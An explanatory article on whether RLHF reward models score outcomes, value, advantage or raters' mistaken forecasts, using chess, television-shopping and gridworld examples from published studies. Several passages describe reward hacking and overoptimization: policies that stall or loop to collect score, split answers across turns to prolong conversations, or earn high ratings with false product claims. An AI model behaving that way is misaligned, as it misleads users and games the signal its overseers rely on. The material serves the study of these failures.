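# How to tell whether a reward model scores outcomes or raters' expectations of outcomes

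## What a reward model's score can mean

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a single number to a piece of behaviour, such as a chatbot's reply or a clip from a game. To train a second model, developers let it act, score what it did with the reward model, and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. When the scores come from human judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it helped turn raw language models into assistants. Developers use it because most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer.

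People often prefer a thing because of what they expect it to lead to. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, and her choice alone doesn't show which. If she dislikes them, a good assistant would look for a healthier ice cream instead of cooking more vegetables. The scores of a reward model trained on such choices have the same ambiguity, and a further one because Alice may be wrong about what vegetables will do for her.

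### From pairs of behaviours to a score

The training data are comparisons. A rater sees two behaviours, usually two replies to the same prompt, and picks one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes the usual construction: developers take a language model and attach a small linear layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into one number. They then fit the numbers to the raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. Writing $\hat r_i$ for the learned score of behaviour $i$, the probability that a rater prefers $i$ to $j$ is

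$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat r_i - \hat r_j)}}$$

Suppose a rater compares two chess clips that start from the same position. In one, the player has just captured the opponent's queen, the strongest piece, and in the other the player has made a quiet move. If the network currently scores the clips 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that the rater picks the queen clip. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice, so it is 0.20 if the rater picks the queen clip and 1.70 if not. Training on each label raises the chosen clip's score relative to the other's, and raises it more when the choice contradicts the current scores. If raters pick the queen clip 82 times in 100, these changes balance when the difference is about 1.5.

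Only the difference between two clips' scores is meaningful. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the predicted probability that a rater prefers one clip to the other, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. The difference reflects how often raters chose one clip over the other, and raters never give reasons for their choices.

The reward model's weights stay fixed while it scores the output of the model in training. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the scores as the principal alignment signal at this stage. Lambert says the reward model takes over the role that the environment has in ordinary reinforcement learning. But its score is an estimate of people's choices, unlike checkmate in a chess game, which doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the position.

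### Reward, value and advantage on a chessboard

Reinforcement learning has exact terms for the difference between liking something and expecting something of it. In Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, an agent in one state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For a chess player, the state is the position on the board, an action is a legal move, and the opponent is part of the environment. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

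Take a player who wants only to win. The textbook's natural rewards for chess are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position in an unfinished game. These numbers are the intrinsic reward, written $r$: how good a state or action is in itself, leaving aside what follows. Capturing a queen has an intrinsic reward of 0. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment to the end of the game. (In tasks that go on indefinitely, a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 usually shrinks later rewards; in chess $\gamma$ can be 1.) The value $V$ of a state is the expected return from there onward, given how the environment works and how the player will go on to play:

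$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s\,\right]$$

If the player wins 80% of games from the position after the capture, draws 10% and loses 10%, the value of that position is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, all of which comes from future results.

Advantage ($A$) compares moves. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the value of taking an action and then playing optimally, minus the value of the state under optimal play. Suppose the 0.7 above assumes optimal play, and the best quiet move would lead to a position worth 0.1. The capture is then the best move available, so the position before it was already worth 0.7. The capture has an advantage of 0 and the quiet move an advantage of −0.6. Taking the queen gains the player nothing by this measure because the gain came a move earlier,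 when the opponent left the queen undefended.

The textbook warns that a learning program rewarded for captures might find a way to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. Such rewards are tempting because wins are rare and captures give the program something to learn from sooner. Suppose capturing the queen exposes the player's own king. After the capture, the player wins 30% of games and loses 70%, a value of −0.4. After a solid alternative, the player wins 60% and loses 40%, a value of 0.2. A flat bonus of 0.9 for capturing a queen raises the capture's value to 0.5, so the program learns the worse move.

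Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that one can reward progress without changing which policies are best. Their method, potential-based shaping, adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$, where the potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. Suppose the potential is 0.9 while the game is in progress and the player is a queen ahead, and 0 otherwise. The grab now gains 0.9 when the queen is captured and loses 0.9 when the game ends, or sooner if the lead disappears. Its total is −0.4 again, and the solid move is still better. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment.

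The value function can itself serve as the potential. Knox and colleagues point out that the shaped reward is then exactly the advantage, so a program that maximizes it still learns the best moves, and learns them easily, because the immediate reward for each move is enough to choose it. If the program is instead rewarded with the value of each position, rather than the change in value, it can earn more by stalling than by winning. A player who receives 0.7 for every move while a queen ahead gets 28 over forty moves, but only 1 for delivering checkmate. Marklund and colleagues use the word "conflation" for a learned score that mixes reward and value in this way.

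### Three readings of one preference

The rater preferred the queen clip, and the network learned a gap of 1.5. The high score might mean that having captured the queen is good in itself. It might correctly predict that the player will go on to win. Or it might reflect only raters' belief that the player will win. In that case, the score measures the rater's forecast: the value that a rater believes a state has, which may be wrong. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, use the same case to separate goals from beliefs. They write that a person may keep choosing clips in which the opponent's queen is captured while caring about the queen only as a step towards winning, and that a system learning from those choices ought to conclude that winning is the sole goal.

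To see how the readings come apart, imagine three raters. A collector enjoys seeing queens captured and does not care who wins. A master wants the player to win and judges positions correctly. A beginner also wants the player to win, and judges positions by counting pieces. Shown an ordinary capture next to a quiet move in a level position, all of them choose the capture. Ten thousand pairs of that sort would produce much the same reward model from any of them. Other pairs would not:

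| Clip compared with a quiet move in a level position | Collector | Master | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen captured, player's king safe | prefers it | prefers it | prefers it |
| Queen captured, but the opponent can now force checkmate in three moves | prefers it | rejects it | prefers it |
| The same clip, with a note that the player was checkmated three moves later | prefers it | rejects it | rejects it |

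The collector's choices follow intrinsic reward, which is the collector's own because the capture is worth 0 to a player who wants only to win. The master's choices follow value. The beginner's choices follow a forecast that is wrong in one kind of position, and the beginner gives it up on learning how the game ended. The master and the beginner, who both want to win, can be told apart by their choices only in positions where the beginner's forecast is wrong.

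The table separates raters more cleanly than it separates reward models. A network trained on the master's choices, but only on ordinary captures, may learn only to detect that a queen is missing, and would then score the trap as the beginner does. A network trained on the beginner's choices, from clips that never included a note about the result, would have had little chance to learn what such a note implies, so it might ignore the note and look like the collector's network. Real raters can also have mixed motives, such as wanting to win and still enjoying a capture. Explaining how raters' forecasts get into the labels, and what the fitting procedure does with them, requires a more formal model of choice than these simplified examples provide.

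### Why a score for advice is always a forecast

A designer who wants to reward a chess program only for winning can wait for the game to end. Text assistants have no comparable final result. People enjoy some qualities of a reply as they read it, such as humor, good prose or a polite tone, but most people ask for advice in order to act on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that in many settings the usefulness of an AI system's output depends on what the user decides after reading it and on what happens next, so it isn't a property of the output itself.

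Suppose a shopper wants a television with an 8K screen, and an assistant replies that the cheapest television has one. The reply is clear and friendly and answers the question, but it is good advice only if that television does have an 8K screen. A rater who reads only the conversation has to guess whether it does, and a reward model that scores only the conversation has to predict it. Without that prediction, the score would measure only qualities such as clarity and friendliness.

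According to Knox and colleagues, the training algorithm commonly treats each reply as a complete one-step problem with no later rewards, even when the reply belongs to a longer conversation. This amounts to setting $\gamma$ to 0. If the score were an intrinsic reward, the policy would learn to ignore everything after the current reply. Knox and colleagues suggest a more favorable interpretation, in which the score is an advantage and already counts the later consequences. On that view, the forecast belongs in the score and should be judged by its accuracy.

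A score for advice contains a forecast, so the useful question is whose forecast it is. When the shopper rates the reply on closing the chat, that is a foresight rating, given before the consequences are known. After the television arrives, the same shopper can give a hindsight rating. The two will differ if the reply was false, and Liang and colleagues stress that the assistant's own words can shift the foresight rating. The reward model might also add its own forecast, since it starts as a language model that has learned a lot about televisions. But its training loss falls when it predicts the rater's choice, whether or not the rater chose well, so if raters repeatedly make the same mistake, the loss favours reproducing it.

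Testing which cues change the score can help to tell these cases apart. The score may change with the stated specifications, or with the confidence of the wording and the amount of detail, which a false reply can supply just as easily. Another test is to add the outcome to the record, in a sentence saying that the screen turned out to be 4K and that the shopper sent it back. Whether the set met the request then no longer has to be predicted, so a score that tracks expected outcomes should fall. If the score does not change, either it measures something in the reply itself or the network has not learned to use that kind of information, and further tests are needed to tell which.

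### Outcome models, process models and overoptimization

For problems with checkable answers, developers can train a reward model on correctness labels instead of preferences. An outcome reward model learns only from whether the final answer is correct. Lambert describes a version that copies the whole solution's label onto every token (a word or piece of a word) and trains the network to predict it at each one. When such a model scores a partial solution, it is in effect forecasting whether the final answer will be correct. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) observes that if only a correct final answer earns reward, a partial solution's value, meaning its expected reward, is its probability of ending correctly. Lambert still distinguishes outcome models from value functions, because an outcome model learns from a fixed set of labelled solutions,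 while a value function in RLHF trains on the current policy's output and changes along with the policy.

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of the reasoning. In the traditional form, Lambert notes, the label marks whether the step is correct, not necessarily whether the solution is on the right path, since a valid line of algebra can fail to lead to an answer. Other developers label a step by how often sampled continuations from it reach the right answer, and a PRM trained that way estimates something much closer to value. In *Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Barth and colleagues (2025) complain that the literature often confuses reward models with value models. Their example is the step of substituting $y = \sqrt{1 - x^2}$ into the equation $x^2 + y^2 = 1$. If only final answers earn reward, the reward for that step is 0, however promising it is, while its value is the reward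 expected from continuing.

These distinctions matter more when developers train a model on the scores, as they do, than when they only use the scores to rank finished work, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. If training goes too far, the score keeps rising while the thing it was meant to measure falls, which is called overoptimization. Liang and colleagues saw this in simulated shopping conversations, where satisfaction ratings rose during training while the users' actual benefit fell below zero. In the chess example, the form of the failure depends on the rater. A policy trained hard on the collector's score will give up won games to take another queen. One trained on the beginner's score will steer for positions that look won to someone counting pieces, including traps, which score as high as positions that are actually won.

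## How raters' forecasts enter the labels and the fitted score

Anticipated reward appeared in learned scores almost as soon as researchers began training large networks on comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) collected choices between pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They fitted a reward model to the choices and trained an agent on its scores. On the robot tasks, agents trained with 1,400 comparisons did slightly better than agents that received the task's true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward may have been easier to learn from because their procedure gave positive scores to all behaviour that is typically followed by high reward.

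Marklund and Van Roy cite this result as a sign that people's choices depend on what they expect to happen after the clip. But the 1,400 comparisons came from a program that picked whichever clip had collected more true reward, regardless of what came next. So any anticipation in the scores came from the fitting, not from raters. One likely cause is that the network learned from whole-clip totals. If a robot's push-off and the burst of speed that follows usually fall within the same clip, the total doesn't show which of them earned the reward.

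The same paper's better evidence about people comes from Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to overtake other cars. An agent that moves at random rarely overtakes, so the game's own reward gives it little to learn from. Human raters tended to prefer any progress towards passing a car, even though their instructions read "Only decide on actions you actually witness in the clip". The agent trained on their choices outperformed one trained by a similar algorithm on the game's reward. The more likely reason for the raters' preference is that closing in on a car usually comes before an overtake, though they may have seen it as good driving in itself.

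Mark Ho and colleagues had found something similar in 2015, in experiments on how people teach with rewards and punishments. According to Marklund and colleagues' summary of that work, people's feedback often reflected how good an action was compared with the best one available, not the immediate reward. A learner that treated the feedback as reward could end up preferring to stay in states with no reward. Suppose a teacher wants a dog to walk down a path to a gate, and gives +2 for each step towards the gate and −1 for each step away. These numbers make sense as corrections. But a dog that adds them up gains 1 every time it steps back and then forward again, so it can keep gaining by never reaching the gate, where the feedback stops.

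### Three models of a rater's choice

Working out what a reward model learns from such labels requires a formula for how raters choose. Most researchers keep the Bradley-Terry formula, with a number $f(\sigma)$ that the rater gives to each clip $\sigma$ in place of the learned score. They disagree about $f$. Let a clip run through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, with action $a_t$ taken in state $s_t$. Christiano and colleagues, and most of those who followed them, assumed that $f$ is the partial return, the sum of intrinsic reward inside the clip:

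$$f_{\text{partial}}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)$$

A rater who chooses this way never forecasts anything.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that raters look instead at how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. They call the total shortfall regret. Its negative is the sum of the advantages, or cumulative advantage, so a rater who dislikes regret has

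$$f_{\text{regret}}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A(s_t, a_t)$$

When every action has only one possible result, each advantage equals $r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$, where $V^*$ is the value under the best possible play. In the sum, the values of all the intermediate states cancel, leaving

$$f_{\text{regret}}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_T) - V^*(s_0)$$

Marklund and Van Roy's alternative is the bootstrapped return, which adds a forecast for the state in which the clip ends and leaves the starting state out:

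$$f_{\text{boot}}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Here $V$ is the rater's own forecast, which may be wrong. The regret model instead uses the true value, $V^*$, so it assumes that raters recognize good play as soon as they see it.

The models can differ widely, as the example of the chess player who cares only about the result shows. In one clip, the player makes a careless move that lowers the value of the position from 0.9 to 0.7. In another, the player is in trouble at −0.6 and finds the best move, which keeps the value at −0.6. Neither clip includes the end of the game, so neither contains any intrinsic reward. Assume the rater judges all four positions correctly.

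| Model of choice | $f$ for the careless move | $f$ for the best move | Chance of choosing the careless clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Regret | −0.2 | 0 | 45% |
| Bootstrapped return | 0.7 | −0.6 | 79% |

A rater who follows regret is grading the player, and one who follows bootstrapped return is choosing which position to be in.

The partial return and regret models also predict different preferences when luck affects the outcome. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, so a rater who follows partial return prefers that clip to one in which the person keeps the money. A rater who follows regret judges the decision to buy, whether or not the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the interface looks.

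### What people chose in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues then tested whether partial return or regret better describes what people do. They built a game in which a van drives across a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination gives a reward of 50 and hitting a sheep gives −50, and either ends the game. An ordinary move gives −1, a move on brick −2, a coin +1 and a roadblock −1. The layout made bad driving easy to spot and the best route hard to find.

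Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk learned these rules, with the rewards described as dollars, and drove the van themselves. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most three moves long. Of 143 participants, Knox and colleagues removed 58 who did poorly on a comprehension test and 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 preferences.

The researchers had set the rewards, so they could compute each clip's partial return and the true values of its first and last states. They could then check how well each model predicted choices it had not been fitted to. They also fitted a more flexible model with separate free weights for the start value, partial return and end value. Its weights below are scaled so that partial return has a weight of 1. Lower loss means better prediction.

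| Model | Weight on start value | Weight on partial return | Weight on end value | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Weights fitted to the choices | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.55 |

People gave almost as much weight to where the van ended up as to what it earned on the way. The bootstrapped return with correct forecasts would have weights of 0, 1 and 1, so the fitted weights lie about halfway between it and regret. In a separate check, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, choices still correlated with how much the van's prospects had changed over the clip (a rank correlation of at least 0.3).

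The differences in loss are modest. A loss of 0.62 corresponds to a probability of roughly 54% for the actual choice, and 0.57 to roughly 56%. Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which partial return and regret disagree, so the size of the gap depends partly on their selection. The experiment is good evidence that forecasts influence choices. But they also taught people the rules and screened out those who hadn't learned them, so it can't show how accurate raters' forecasts are in less familiar settings.

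Reward functions fitted to a few dozen preferences led to near-optimal driving more often under the regret model than under partial return. With several hundred preferences, both models always led to near-optimal driving. But the data included extra pairs that Knox and colleagues had chosen specifically to help the partial return model, such as a clip that ends the game paired with one that doesn't. Without these pairs, the partial return model produced policies that did worse than moving at random.

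The way preferences are collected can change how much raters forecast. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to move people towards partial return or regret while keeping the rewards the same. Showing people the computed quantity for each clip brought their choices closer to the intended model, and so did training them to follow it. Rewording the question had a significant effect only for some models in some settings. When people had to learn a model in one game and apply it in another, the training failed for one of the models, possibly because it was too tiring. A developer who knows only that raters "chose the better clip" therefore doesn't know how much the labels reflect forecasts.

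### When the fit takes a forecast for a reward

Suppose that raters choose by bootstrapped return while the training assumes partial return. Marklund and colleagues worked out what the reward model then learns in the simplest case, where each clip is a single step and both clips in a pair start from the same state $s_0$. One leads to $s_1$ and the other to $s_1'$. In their setting intrinsic reward depends only on the state, so the difference that drives the rater's choice is

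$$\big[r(s_0) + V(s_1)\big] - \big[r(s_0) + V(s_1')\big] = V(s_1) - V(s_1')$$

The reward of the shared starting state cancels, and only the forecasts remain. The reward model has no separate place for a forecast. It gives each state one number, $\hat r$, and predicts the choice from the sum over the states in the clip, including the last:

$$\big[\hat r(s_0) + \hat r(s_1)\big] - \big[\hat r(s_0) + \hat r(s_1')\big] = \hat r(s_1) - \hat r(s_1')$$

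With unlimited data, the training loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the real ones. Different score gaps give different probabilities, so the gaps themselves must then be equal: $\hat r(s_1) - \hat r(s_1') = V(s_1) - V(s_1')$. If $s_1'$ also appears in a comparison with some third state, the same holds for that pair, and adding the two equations fixes the gap between $s_1$ and the third state. When chains of comparisons link all the states, the result is

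$$\hat r(s) = V(s) + k$$

for some constant $k$. The network has learned the forecast and stored it where the training algorithm expects a reward.

The theorem has strict conditions: raters must follow the formula exactly, the network must be able to give every state any score, and the comparisons must all be between single steps from a common start. But the proof does not assume that $V$ is correct. If a beginner at chess thinks a position with an extra queen is worth 0.7, but the opponent can force checkmate from it, the position's learned score is 0.7 plus the constant, although its true value is −1.

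Scores can also fall between reward and value. Marklund and colleagues say that a score conflates the two to degree $\beta$ if, for some $c > 0$ and some $k$,

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1 - \beta)\, r + \beta V^*$$

with $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1. The numbers $c$ and $k$ are there because stretching a score, or adding a constant to it everywhere, doesn't change which policy has the highest average score in a task that goes on indefinitely. (For such tasks they measure value relative to the average reward, since the plain sum would be infinite.) Take a level chess position worth 0, a position with a safe extra queen worth 0.7, and checkmate, with a reward and a value of 1. At $\beta = 0.1$ the three score 0, 0.07 and 1, and at $\beta = 1$ they score 0, 0.7 and 1. A small $\beta$ isn't necessarily a small problem, since Marklund and colleagues built a three-state environment in which even slight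 conflation leads to the worst possible policy.

The definition uses the true value, so it doesn't cover every score that contains a forecast. In the example, the beginner's trap would have an intrinsic reward of 0, a true value of −1 and the same learned score as the safe extra queen. No choice of $\beta$, $c$ and $k$ satisfies the equation for both queen positions, because they have the same left-hand side but different right-hand sides. Marklund and colleagues expect the definition to be too strict for real reward models, whose scores are unlikely to be an exact blend of any quantities.

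With longer clips, the forecast for the last state is one term among many, and Marklund and colleagues expect the fit to recover some mixture of reward and value. The mixture depends on which clips developers show. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, two actions in the same state have intrinsic rewards of 0 and 0.5, and either can lead by chance to a good state worth 1 or a bad one worth −1. If raters compare the worse action followed by the good state with the better action followed by the bad state, the bootstrapped returns are 0 + 1 = 1 and 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so raters pick the worse action about 82% of the time. A reward model that scores only states and actions will rank the worse action higher if it is trained on enough such pairs. This happens even though the raters' forecasts are correct, because the fit attributes a chance outcome to the action.

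### When the fit learns an advantage

In their paper on optimal advantage, Knox and colleagues start from the same mistaken assumption in training but reach a more reassuring conclusion. In their setup, raters choose between clips by regret. Let $g(s, a)$ be the number the network gives to an action in a state. Training adds up $g$ over each clip and adjusts it until the totals predict the raters' choices. Regret-based choices depend on totals of the advantage $A(s, a)$, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one. The function that predicts these choices perfectly is therefore the advantage, so developers who believe they have learned a reward have learned the advantage instead.

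If the network learns the advantage exactly, using it as a reward does no harm, because the advantage is the true reward with potential-based shaping added. The discount factor makes no difference, because the best action in every state scores 0 and discounted zeros still add up to zero. In a test on 100 gridworlds (small tasks where an agent moves between cells), a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned advantage than with the true reward.

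A network trained on limited data learns only an approximation of the advantage, in which the best action might score +0.1 in one state and −0.3 in another. These small errors can add up if an agent can return to where it started. With the true advantage, no loop can have a positive total, but if a loop of four moves has a total learned score of +0.2, an agent that maximizes its total will repeat the loop forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will hurry to end the episode, even in a task where it should continue.

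Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small gridworlds. They varied the number of preferences (10, 100 or 1,000), the clip length (one or two steps) and whether the choices were noisy, for 1,080 runs in all. In each run they compared two uses of the learned function: taking the highest-scoring action in each state, and treating the function as a reward and maximizing the total. The two uses did equally well in 1,005 runs. For the other 75, the researchers predicted which use would do better from the sign of the best loop's total and from whether the task's best policies end the episode. They were right in 73, and in the remaining two both uses came close to the best possible result.

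Knox and colleagues also found a remedy that works when raters follow regret. Subtracting the best action's score from all the scores in the same state makes the best action score exactly 0, and after this correction the two uses performed identically in all 90 gridworlds. The researchers don't recommend the correction in practice, because if raters chose by partial return, it could change which policies are best. A milder remedy is to add clips that continue past the end of an episode with zero-reward steps. This moved the best actions' scores closer to 0, but not all the way.

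All these preferences came from the regret formula, so the experiments show what follows if raters choose by regret, but not whether they do. The evidence that they do comes from the delivery game, where the weight on the starting state was only about half of what the regret formula requires.

### The offset for each starting state

Marklund and colleagues warn that the standard fit can teach an agent a disastrous goal, while Knox and colleagues find that it can preserve the best policies. Both assume that raters look ahead, yet fit the raters' choices as if they were based on partial return. They reach different conclusions because of how the score treats a clip's starting state.

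Take two actions, $a$ and $a'$, from the same state $s$. Let $Q(s, a)$ be the value of taking $a$ and then playing as well as possible, so that $A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V^*(s)$. Assume that the rater's forecasts are correct and that each action has a single outcome. A rater who follows bootstrapped return compares

$$Q(s, a) - Q(s, a')$$

and a rater who follows regret compares

$$\big[Q(s, a) - V^*(s)\big] - \big[Q(s, a') - V^*(s)\big] = Q(s, a) - Q(s, a')$$

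Both raters choose with the same probabilities, so no quantity of such comparisons can tell them apart. The fitted score has to reproduce the difference and nothing else, which leaves

$$g(s, a) = Q(s, a) + b(s)$$

where $b(s)$ can be any number for each starting state. Setting $b(s) = 0$ gives a value-like score, and setting $b(s) = -V^*(s)$ gives the advantage. Both have the same training loss.

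Same-start comparisons don't determine $b$. In Marklund and colleagues' proof, the form of the reward model does, because the model gives a state the same score no matter where the agent came from. A state that is the outcome of one comparison can be the starting point of another, so the score cannot include a separate adjustment for each start, and the fitted score is the value. Knox and colleagues let the score depend on the state and the action, which allows such an adjustment. Their clips started from randomly chosen states, so most pairs compared behaviour from different starts, and regret-based choices in those pairs push $b(s)$ towards $-V^*(s)$ plus a constant.

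If raters had followed bootstrapped return, the same cross-start pairs would have pushed $b(s)$ towards a constant, and the score would have been value-like. The people in the delivery game subtracted about half of the start value, so a score fitted to their comparisons across starting states should fall between value and advantage. Which of the two it is closer to could well change with the wording of the question.

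The leftover constant can also matter. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step's reward doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, but the agent now receives 1 per step and gets the most reward by never reaching the goal. Christiano and colleagues avoided some of this problem by removing variable-length episodes, though their stated reason was that when an episode ends can reveal the task.

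### One reply or a whole conversation

Chat data consist almost entirely of same-start comparisons. The state is the prompt $x$, including any earlier conversation, and the action is the reply $y$. Raters see two replies to one prompt, so the labels constrain only $g(x, y) - g(x, y')$. A model that scores two replies to a medical question at 5 and 3, and two replies to a request for a poem at −1 and −3, fits the labels exactly as well as one that scores both pairs at 1 and −1. Raters expressed no preference about the offset that a real network adds to each prompt's scores. The offset comes from the network's initial weights, its architecture and how it generalizes.

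When developers train a policy one reply at a time, the offset $b(x)$ is harmless because it is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it doesn't change which reply scores highest. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make the related point that single-step training of language models in effect removes the differences between models of preference.

The offset starts to matter once training adds up scores over several turns. Because $Q = A + V^*$, the total for a conversation is

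$$\sum_t g(x_t, y_t) = \sum_t A(x_t, y_t) + \sum_t \big[V^*(x_t) + b(x_t)\big]$$

The advantages reward good replies. The other sum depends only on which prompts the conversation passes through, which the policy influences because its replies affect what the user writes next. The sum vanishes when $b = -V^*$, but with any other offset the policy may be able to gain by steering the user towards prompts with a high offset or, if the sum is positive at every turn, by keeping the conversation going.

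Suppose a shopper asks a question whose full answer is worth 1. The assistant can answer fully, which ends the conversation, or partly, which annoys the shopper and leads to a follow-up question. The annoyance counts as −0.2, and fully answering the follow-up is again worth 1. At the first prompt, the full answer has a value of 1 and the partial answer a value of −0.2 + 1 = 0.8, so a rater who forecasts correctly prefers the full answer 55% of the time. The value-like and advantage-like scores both fit that label perfectly.

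| What the training adds up | Full answer at once | Partial answer, then full answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic reward | 1 | −0.2 + 1 = 0.8 |
| Advantage-like score | 0 | −0.2 + 0 = −0.2 |
| Value-like score | 1 | 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 |

A policy trained one reply at a time gives the full answer under either score. A policy trained on the total score across replies also gives the full answer if the score is advantage-like. If the score is value-like, the policy learns to split the answer over several replies, and it will keep doing so if the shopper is patient enough.

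Knox and colleagues' reading of a chatbot's score as an advantage therefore holds only if the best reply to every prompt scores 0, which comparisons between replies to the same prompt can't ensure. A developer could estimate the missing offset as the highest score among many sampled replies to a prompt and subtract it, but the estimate would depend on how good those replies were. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that, as far as they knew, preferences over multi-turn interactions were not yet widely used in training, so the problem had probably not yet arisen for most chat models. It would matter more if developers reused scores from single replies to train assistants over long tasks.

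Correcting the offset $b(x)$ doesn't remove errors in the rater's forecast. Marklund and Van Roy describe a rater who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right. Under that belief, moving left from the leftmost cell has the highest advantage, so an agent rewarded with the rater's advantages walks into the wall. A false belief can also affect the score of a single reply. If a rater believes a false claim about a television's screen and expects the purchase to go well, the reply containing the claim gets the higher score at that prompt, and no choice of $b(x)$ changes the order of the replies.

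## Separating reward from forecast with comparisons and edited inputs

A rater's false belief about a television can decide which of two replies gets the higher score, and the labels look the same as they would if the belief were true. Developers who suspect this can either collect new labels on pairs chosen so that reward and forecast rank the replies differently, or edit the texts that a trained reward model scores and see how the scores change.

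### Fitting reward and forecast separately

The standard fit uses one function to explain every choice. Marklund and Van Roy fit two functions to the same choices, a reward $r_\theta(s,a)$ for each action in each state and a forecast $V_\theta(s)$ for each state. The choice formula and the loss stay the same, and each clip's number becomes the bootstrapped return computed from the two learned functions:

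$$f_\theta(\sigma) = \sum_t r_\theta(s_t,a_t) + V_\theta(s_T)$$

After training, the developer uses $r_\theta$ as the reward and can read $V_\theta$ as a record of what the rater expected.

We can tell the two functions apart because reward counts at every step of a clip, while the forecast counts only at the end. Two clips that end in the same state have the same forecast, so any preference between them must come from reward. Once we know the rewards, we can infer the forecasts by comparing clips with different endings.

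Marklund and Van Roy's alignment theorem gives conditions under which this works. It connects preferences between clips, which raters can report, with preferences between endless futures, which are what the developer wants to know. The first axiom is that some reward function ranks the futures, so that the rater prefers whichever has more expected reward in total. The second is that the rater has a single picture of how things continue after any clip, and prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. (In that picture the effect of the clip must fade, so that the share of time spent in each state in the long run doesn't depend on where the clip ended.)

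Given both axioms, some reward function and some forecast together reproduce all the rater's choices, and the reward function in any such pair ranks the endless futures as the rater would. This holds even if the rater is wrong about the future, because false beliefs change the forecast but change the reward only by a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking of futures that all last forever.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated raters and a robot in a five-by-five grid. Both raters want the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. Each step there is worth 1, and everything else is worth 0. One rater knows that the walls are solid, but the other believes, like the rater in the treasure example, that the grid wraps around, which would put every other corner only a step or two from the goal. As a result, only the second rater likes clips that end in corners.

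The fit recovered the same reward function from both sets of choices. Reducing the typical error to 0.1, on a scale from 0 for the least rewarding state to 1 for the most rewarding, took about 15,000 comparisons. That is 600 for each of the 25 cells, although Marklund and Van Roy had made the task harder by removing all pairs that ended in the same cell.

Multiplying the first rater's forecasts by 2, 4 or 8 slowed learning markedly. This follows from the formula for choices. If the forecasts for two clips differ by 8, the rater already picks the clip with the higher forecast 99.97% of the time, and adding a reward of 1 to that clip raises this to 99.99%. Very few datasets are large enough to show the difference. If both clips end in the same cell, the forecasts cancel, and the same reward raises the chance of picking the rewarded clip from 50% to 73%. Learning was faster with such pairs,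 and the advantage grew with the size of the forecasts.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

More data can't replace the axioms. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner, which turns goals into actions and may make mistakes. They prove that every reward function is compatible with every behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, a rater who picks the queen clip may want to win and judge positions well, or may want to lose and mistake winning positions for losing ones and vice versa.

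Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when faced with such ambiguity, doesn't help here. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description, so the rater who wants to lose is about as simple an explanation as the one who wants to win. One of the simplest explanations is a person with no foresight who receives a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they did. In the terms used for the chess clips, that person is a collector who values everything they choose for its own sake.

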